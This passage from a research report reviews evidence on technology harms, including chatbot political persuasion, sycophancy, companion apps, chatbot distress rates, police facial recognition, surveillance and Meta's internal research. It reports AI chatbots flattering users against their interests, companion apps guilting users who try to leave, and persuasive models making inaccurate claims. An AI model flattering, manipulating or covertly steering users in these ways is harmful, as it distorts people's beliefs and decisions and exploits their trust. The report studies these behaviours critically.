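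The aggressive design might do less well in a real shop, because a shopper who meets an obstacle can close the page, whereas survey participants want to finish and collect their fee. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a more natural setting, with a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices people saw on the websites they visited. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, and purely visual tricks, such as a brighter button, had smaller effects.

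Dark patterns are common as well as effective. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) crawled popular English-language shopping sites. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) reports that the crawl found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of 11,286 sites, or about one in nine. The crawler worked from page text, so it would have missed tricks that depend on colour or layout, and the count is now seven years old.

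Knowing about dark patterns doesn't seem to protect people much. The University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* describes later work in which Strahilevitz, the computer scientist Marshini Chetty and the law professor Matthew Kugler found that dark patterns in privacy settings still worked on people whose task was to protect their privacy.

### Political persuasion by chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots so far. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told most of the models to argue for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's position compared with people who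 had no such conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, although many people expect AI to persuade by tailoring its message to each person. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. This matters for misuse because anyone can download a small model and use it without a company's safeguards.

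The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated more accurate than not. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated persuasive effect was 15.9 points and nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

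The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The better explanation is that people respond to a large number of relevant-sounding claims, and a model starts to make errors when it has to produce 20 or more of them in one conversation. The resulting persuasion contains a good deal of misinformation, but it is not clearly either deception or manipulation.

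*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of about 6,500 people exchanged a few messages with a chatbot about real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved preferences by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained after 41 days. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. The US effect may have been smaller because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about two very familiar candidates. Forbidding the chatbot to use facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, while forbidding personalisation made no significant difference. The median claim scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning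 candidates were less accurate than those arguing for left-leaning ones, but inaccuracy did not make them more persuasive.

Both teams found personalisation of little use. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found the same, and also found that an interactive exchange was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text, and their study is the better guide because its sample was far larger.

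*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than any of them. Some companies' frontier safety frameworks already treat this kind of ability as a danger.

### From paid participants to voters

These experiments measure how a conversation affects people who have agreed to have it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee after two exchanges. Participants averaged seven, so they weren't bored, but outside a survey few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, which could make them more guarded than ordinary users, or more attentive. Suspicion does seem to matter,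 since in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who saw the chatbot as politically biased were persuaded less.

The average effect across an electorate depends on how many voters are exposed. As a rough calculation, if 5% of American voters had one conversation like those in the 2024 experiment, and a third of the 2.9-point effect lasted until polling day, the average effect across all voters would be about 0.05 points out of 100. Rival campaigns using the same method would cancel out some of that. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and a slant built into a popular assistant would reach them without a campaign having to recruit them.

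This last possibility is closer to manipulation, because the user would not know about the aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs during everyday requests for advice. The experiments measured short-term shifts, so how long the shifts last is unknown.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people giving advice did. One test, described in the preprint, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where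 the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero only because of how the posts were chosen, and individual readers no doubt sometimes disagreed with the verdict.

They then tested the effects of the flattery. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large when people read about an invented conflict instead, so studies that rely on imagined situations may overstate the problem.

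The live experiment found large effects for one short chat, but it measured participants' intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologised. Both groups talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether someone with a flattering chatbot does worse than someone with no chatbot, who might have asked an equally flattering friend.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. This result from real people supports the assumption behind the simulations in which training on user feedback taught a chatbot to please users in ways that harmed them.

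### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and most earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly with each of six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two coders checked the replies for emotional pressure, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hints of something the user would miss, or a character grabbing the user's arm.

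| App | Farewells that met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37.4% average that De Freitas and colleagues report excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave politely, but this does not establish that the other companies designed theirs to pressure people to stay. Character.ai, for example, offers millions of characters created by its users, and a character may be clingy because its creator wrote it that way or because the model learned the behavior from fiction. Again, it is easier to judge what the company could have foreseen than what it intended.

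To test whether the pressure works, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. After 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, participants sent a goodbye message and got a randomly chosen reply. On average, those who got an ordinary farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages, while those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Every other kind of pressure also kept people longer, but by less. Enjoyment did not explain these effects, but curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. Many participants kept replying out of politeness while repeating that they had to leave.

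An extra minute and a half is a small harm, if it is one at all. It was also measured in a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the effect might be larger or smaller with a companion someone has talked to for a year. In three sets of conversations with other chatbots, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell. If the same were true of the five commercial apps, users would meet this pressure to stay in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The share would be higher in long conversations, where farewells are more common, so the most attached users would probably meet it most often. The tactics may not be profitable, since participants in a further experiment judged them manipulative and said they would be more likely to abandon the app.

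### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Dependence takes longer than a single chat to develop. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

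The differences between the groups were tiny. With time spent on the chatbot held constant, people using either voice ended up less lonely than those using text, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. The results gave little support to the fear that a warm, expressive voice would make people dependent, at least at these low levels of use.

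The result that attracts most attention is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the trial lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after accounting for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month, could explain both the long chats and the loneliness. The tracking studies of social media have the same problem.

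Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did time with other people, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible reasons. In the deactivation experiment on AI tools mentioned earlier, people who stopped using the tools were less lonely and had more social contact. Most participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never tried a companion app, so the results are weak evidence about people who spend every evening with a chatbot.

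### Counting distress in chat logs

A trial of a thousand people will not reveal rare, serious harms. A few have reached the courts, but only AI companies hold records large enough to estimate how common the warning signs are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of weekly users who showed signs of severe distress or strong attachment to the chatbot. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values.

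ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. For conversations, Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million a day.

| Sign | Rate | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people a week |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
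| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality (Anthropic) | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 conversations a day |
| User appears to have adopted a distorted belief (Anthropic) | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 conversations a day |
| User appears to have taken an action out of line with their values (Anthropic) | 0.018% of conversations | 18,000 conversations a day |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The Anthropic figures are also based on the assumption that other companies' chatbots and users resemble Claude's, which Sharma and colleagues doubt.

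Multiplying a small rate by a huge number of users also multiplies the classifier's mistakes. The share of users that a classifier flags is:

share flagged = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

The estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning depends on the classifier's error rates. If the classifier detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, the true share is about 0.06%, or 500,000 people, and two thirds of those flagged are false alarms. If it raises no false alarms but misses half the real cases, the true number is 2.4 million. OpenAI warns about this problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, but it did not publish the error rates needed to correct the figures. They are best read as a range from hundreds of thousands to a few million people.

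Sharma and colleagues published a check of the classifier against a person's ratings of 50 conversations. It gave exactly the same severity in 74% of judgments and came within one level in 96%. They had deliberately filled the sample with severe cases, so the check reveals little about false alarms among ordinary conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. In a good many of the conversations flagged because the user seemed to treat the AI as a master, the user was in fact ordering the AI to call *them* master. Other errors lower the estimate. An initial filter discarded about 12% of the relevant conversations, and someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never come back to tell it.

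The rates also don't show that chatbots cause the distress. Some people would have been suicidal anyway, and chatbots may have helped some of them. OpenAI's figures mainly show how many people in crisis talk to a chatbot, so the quality of its replies matters whatever caused the crisis. The company estimates that a 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. It judged the replies by its own standards, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another about 71% to 77% of the time.

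The Anthropic records come closer to showing harm. Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality by agreeing with what they already believed, including that intelligence agencies were stalking them or that God had chosen them. Some users then ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were risky in some way, the highest rate for any topic, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

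Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was still above average where there were signs that users had adopted a false belief, and fell below average only where they had acted and tended to regret it. This matches what Cheng and colleagues found with flattery. But companies don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training. The company had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts written to invite bad advice, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common harmful deference was.

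## Surveillance, facial recognition and automated decisions in use

Nobody chooses to appear in a police face search, whereas people do choose, at least at first, to open a social media app or a chatbot. Few people know what software ranks them for medical care or checks their benefit claims. Randomised experiments on such systems are rare, so the evidence comes mainly from software audits and records of what happened to particular people.

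### How a face search works

Facial recognition software finds the face in a photo, and a neural network turns it into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photos of the same person and different for photos of different people. The software then compares templates and gives each pair a similarity score. Face unlock on a phone makes one such comparison. In a police search, the software compares a photo of an unknown person with every face in a database and ranks them by score.

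*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the main public tests of facial recognition software, describes two ways of using the software's ranking of faces by similarity. The operator can set a threshold and see only faces that score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more of the people it should find. Police investigators have traditionally used no threshold and asked for a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight faces belong to the wrong people, and an investigator has to rule them out. The scores don't help much, because they are not probabilities.

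Facial recognition software is very accurate in good conditions. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes a test in which Patrick Grother of NIST put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people. Ten algorithms ranked that portrait first when he searched with a 2021 photo, and even with one taken in full profile. He expects a leading algorithm to find anyone in the database if the stored photo isn't too old and the new one is good enough, with exceptions such as twins. But a tiny, blurred image can score highly against a stranger's photo, and security footage is often poor.

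### Why a low error rate still produces false matches

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, and police search a database of 10 million faces:

wrong candidates per search = 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

The culprit may be a 101st candidate or may not be there at all. An error rate of 1 in 100 million would produce only one wrong candidate in every ten searches, but raising the threshold to reach that rate would also mean missing more culprits.

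The calculation assumes that the software compares the photo with each face separately. Many algorithms do, but some adjust their scores so that false matches hardly increase as the database grows. NIST therefore recommends testing searches directly.

A large database also magnifies differences between groups. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the database produces an average of 0.2 false matches (20,000 ÷ 100,000), and a search for a man who isn't in it produces 0.008 (80,000 ÷ 10 million). A thousand searches of each kind would give about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, although women make up only a fifth of the database.

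### Error rates by group

The best-known audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photo. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, and NIST complains that press coverage often confuses the two. In 2019 NIST tested algorithms that identify people and found that most were more accurate for some groups than for others.

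NIST's latest facial recognition results, from December 2025, still show more false matches for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with some exceptions. NIST set one algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. That algorithm confused Nigerian women over 65 with one another about once in 72 comparisons, and Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000.

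NIST found these gaps using good portraits, so poor photos don't explain them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that developers may have trained the software on too few faces from some groups. Photo quality matters more for the opposite error, failing to recognise someone, which can happen when a camera underexposes dark skin.

The gaps also vary widely by product. Allowing for the make-up of the database, NIST estimated that one algorithm falsely matched West African women about 4 times as often as Eastern European women, and another about 60 times as often. The top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

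Police don't always use the top-ranked algorithms. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million photos of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an audit by the National Physical Laboratory. NPL (2025) tested the software they were using, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5. It found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. For people who were not in the database, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives these rates of false matches:

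| Person in the photo | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

These rates come from a lower threshold setting, and the Home Office would not say which threshold police use. Cognitec replied that later versions of its software had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

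Police had known about the bias for over a year. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. The complaint may have been reasonable, because nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct. But the reversal also restored a bias that mostly harmed women, younger people and ethnic minorities. The data protection regulator, the ICO, could not object because nobody had told it about the bias, which it complained about in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

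The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias. NPL's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, a separate test of a live camera system, found no significant differences between groups at the two stricter of three thresholds. A difference can miss statistical significance because it is small or because the test had too few false matches to detect it.

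### Wrongful arrests

At least 16 people in the United States have publicly reported that police arrested them after a false face match. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 of them, arrested from 2019 to 2025. Two more cases are not on that list. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database, and police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio the same year. Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026.

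Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail and lost her job after several people failed to check a facial recognition match. Someone had withdrawn money from other people's accounts at banks in Maryland, where Williams had never been. A bank investigator sent a security image to an email list of police and private investigators, and a member of the list ran a face search and sent back her name. Detectives compared the photos by eye and thought they looked alike. They did not check whether she had been in Maryland, and they did not tell the court about the software when they applied for a warrant.

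In at least seven cases, police put the software's candidate in a photo line-up and a witness picked that person out. The witness's choice isn't independent confirmation, because the software has already searched a huge database for the face most like the culprit's, and the other people in the line-up usually look less like the culprit. Even two witnesses can easily make the same mistake about a lookalike. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police defended the arrest of Robert Dillon, a Florida man, on the grounds that two witnesses had identified him.

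Police also overlooked obvious differences. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted. Most of the people on the list are Black. That fits the higher error rates for Black people in tests, but it could also reflect whose photos are in police databases and which suspects police search for.

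Many police departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. Osorio's complaint says that Florence had such a policy. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed and said that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The same month, British inspectors found that some investigators did not know that matches were not evidence, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

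Most of these cases came to light through lawsuits, civil liberties groups and journalists. People can't complain about the software if they never learn that police used it, and an innocent person may accept a plea deal before anyone finds out. The ACLU's *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn’t Commit* says Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was unusual in that the public knows about it. By November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

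The number of searches by American police is also unknown, so even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not give a rate. Sixteen cases could mean that such arrests are very rare or that few become known. The cases are much better evidence about the cause, because the same failures recur: a plausible lookalike, a contaminated line-up and no check of the person's alibi. In response, Detroit has barred its officers from requesting a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

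### What police gain

Supporters of police facial recognition point mainly to arrests. Gikay (2026), an academic who opposes bans, cites a Metropolitan Police report that officers made more than 900 arrests of wanted people in one year using live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. According to the same report, the system raised only 10 false alerts in about 3.1 million scans, although eight involved people who were Black or from another ethnic minority. A watchlist of a few thousand faces gives the software far fewer chances to make a mistake than a database of 19 million. After a false alert in London, police held Shaun Thompson, an activist against knife crime, for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

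In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the British Home Office credits the technology with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. That figure doesn't show how many of them police would have caught anyway, or how many were convicted. In 2024, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues provided stronger evidence, using data from 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. They found that violent crime, particularly homicide, fell after police adopted facial recognition, and they found no sign that racial gaps in arrests for violence widened. Cities that buy the technology may have improved their policing in other ways at the same time, so these findings only suggest a benefit.

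### How far surveillance has spread

London's first permanent facial recognition cameras went live in Croydon in October 2025, and children as young as 12 have appeared on British watchlists, according to INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*. Parliament had passed no law specifically for the technology. In November 2026 the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

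In the United States, immigration officers can now scan faces in the street. The news site 404 Media revealed in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given its officers a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which checks a face against government databases of about 200 million images. According to an internal document, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photos for 15 years, including those of citizens. A false match is especially dangerous here because an officer can act on it before anyone investigates.

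Licence plate readers record the movements of drivers who are not suspected of anything. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, lets police forces search one another's cameras. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The office said it was worried about her safety. Local police had also run searches for immigration officers. The cameras can help find stolen cars and missing children, but police need no new equipment to use a network built for those purposes in immigration or abortion cases.

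Commercial spyware reaches fewer people but reveals far more about each, since it can read messages on a phone before they are encrypted. WhatsApp announced in January 2025 that spyware from the company Paragon had targeted about 90 users, including journalists and activists. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later confirmed infections on journalists' phones. ICE revived its contract with Paragon in summer 2025.

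The most extreme documented use of predictive software is in Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities detained very many Uyghurs and other Muslims. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's phone app in 2019 and found that lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, could attract suspicion. According to leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the detention camps, and arrested 706 more. These documents are old, and outsiders have little access to check how the system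 works now. The harm didn't depend on technical errors, because the state had decided to detain people for ordinary behaviour and the software helped to find them.

Much of the underlying technology began as academic research. In *Nature* in 2025, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues traced papers from a leading computer vision conference to the patents that cited them. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance grew fivefold, and most of the papers and patents involved detecting or analysing people. A patent doesn't prove that anyone built or used the invention, but the study shows that computer vision research commonly leads to surveillance patents. Few AI safety papers study surveillance.

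### Effects on protest, reading and speech

Surveillance may also change the behaviour of people it never misidentifies. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Governments bought more of the technology after protests. To estimate its effect, the researchers used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather led to fewer protests where governments had bought more facial recognition. This is unusually good evidence that surveillance can suppress dissent, although governments that buy the technology may also change their policing in other ways.

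Studies have found milder effects in democracies. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects then fell sharply. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a drop in Google searches for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the US government. Both studies measure the effect of news about surveillance that had been going on for years. They can't show whether people stopped reading out of fear, or what those people lost by stopping.

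In an experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants that the government might monitor what they did online, then showed them a post about American air strikes. Among those who believed most people disagreed with them, the reminder made some less willing to give their opinion. This supports fear as an explanation, but Stoycheff only asked participants, immediately afterwards, what they would do.

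### Automated decisions about care and benefits

The health-care software mentioned at the start of the report is one of the few commercial decision systems that outside researchers have examined in detail. American hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) obtained the software's scores and the medical records for patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. Black patients at that cut-off had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

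The software did not use race, and it predicted each patient's future medical costs, as designed, about equally well for both groups. But cost was a poor measure of need, because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would raise Black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which cut the bias by 84%.

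By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply software of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. The number of people harmed is smaller, though the two are often confused, because most of those patients would not have qualified for extra help under any formula. The audit did not measure how much sicker the patients who missed out became.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal left much clearer evidence of harm to families, but less evidence of how much the software was to blame. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed the claims with the highest scores but received no explanation of the scores, so human review was a weak safeguard.

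Under the tax administration's rules, a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare fee, could then lead officials to demand the entire benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost custody of their children. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It initially put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but many more people later applied for compensation.

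Not all of those 26,000 cases were failures of AI. Some dated from before the model existed, and in others investigators cut off every family that used a particular childcare agency because they suspected the agency of fraud. Nobody has established how many families the model picked out. A fairer model would have chosen different families to investigate, but any family with a missing signature would still have faced the same ruinous demand.

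## What court cases and company documents show

In 2026, American lawyers showed judges and juries a great deal of Meta's internal research, emails and chat messages. The resulting verdicts were on legal questions, which are often narrower than the headlines suggest.

### Meta's own research

In January 2026 Haidt and Rausch's team at New York University published *Meta's Internal Research*, an online catalogue of 31 Meta studies that the company had not meant to release. According to After Babel's announcement of the catalogue, whistleblowers leaked some of the studies and others came out in litigation.

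The best-known internal finding became public in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal quoted a Meta slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already struggled with body image. It added that on the other 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. Both statements can be true, because the slide gave only the result for body image.

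Other company documents appear in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In an August 2022 presentation, Meta's researchers estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% were on the app late enough at night to lose sleep. In June 2019 the company found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them. In 2020 an employee wrote in a chat that one feature, People You May Know, was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

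The findings about groomers are better evidence of harm than the survey answers. A teenager who says that Instagram makes her feel worse may be mistaken about the cause, but it's clear without a controlled study that software shouldn't introduce children to people who want to abuse them. However, the 80% figure that the judge quoted came from one employee in a chat and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

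Most of these documents are public because a whistleblower or an opposing lawyer thought they would damage Meta. One Meta presentation from May 2020 drew on nearly 80 of the company's own product studies, so the 31 in the catalogue are probably a small part of the total, and the unseen ones may be more reassuring. This selection matters a lot when judging how harmful Instagram is, but much less when judging whether Meta knew about a particular problem, because one document can settle that.

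### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happens when people stop using Facebook, in a project code-named Project Mercury. The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by Motley Rice, a law firm representing American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result, dismissing it internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company.

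Some staff disagreed. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison" and added an unhappy face. Another worried that keeping quiet would be like what the tobacco industry did when it knew "cigs were bad". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawyers had relied on "cherry-picked quotes". The underlying documents were not public at the time, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

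The complaint about the media narrative is valid in one respect, since participants' expectations can affect the results. Nearly every published trial of quitting has this weakness. It is a reason to design a better study or publish the results with a warning rather than stop the research.

In the same year, however, Meta was helping outside academics with a much larger deactivation experiment, and they were free to publish the small improvement in mood that it found. So Meta did not suppress all research of this kind, and Mercury's result is in the same direction as the published one. *Insurance Journal*'s account gives no effect sizes for Mercury, so it adds little to what the published trials show about how much harm Facebook does. If the filing is accurate, the account is more informative about Meta's conduct.

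The lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury would contradict that statement only if it had measured teenage girls separately.

### New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023. In the first of the trial's two parts, which ended on 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The state had sought about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

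The jury reached the 75,000 figure after the judge told them to work out how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. It is not a count of injured children. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. The judge also excluded most of the evidence about harm to the state as a whole from this part of the trial to avoid confusing the jury.

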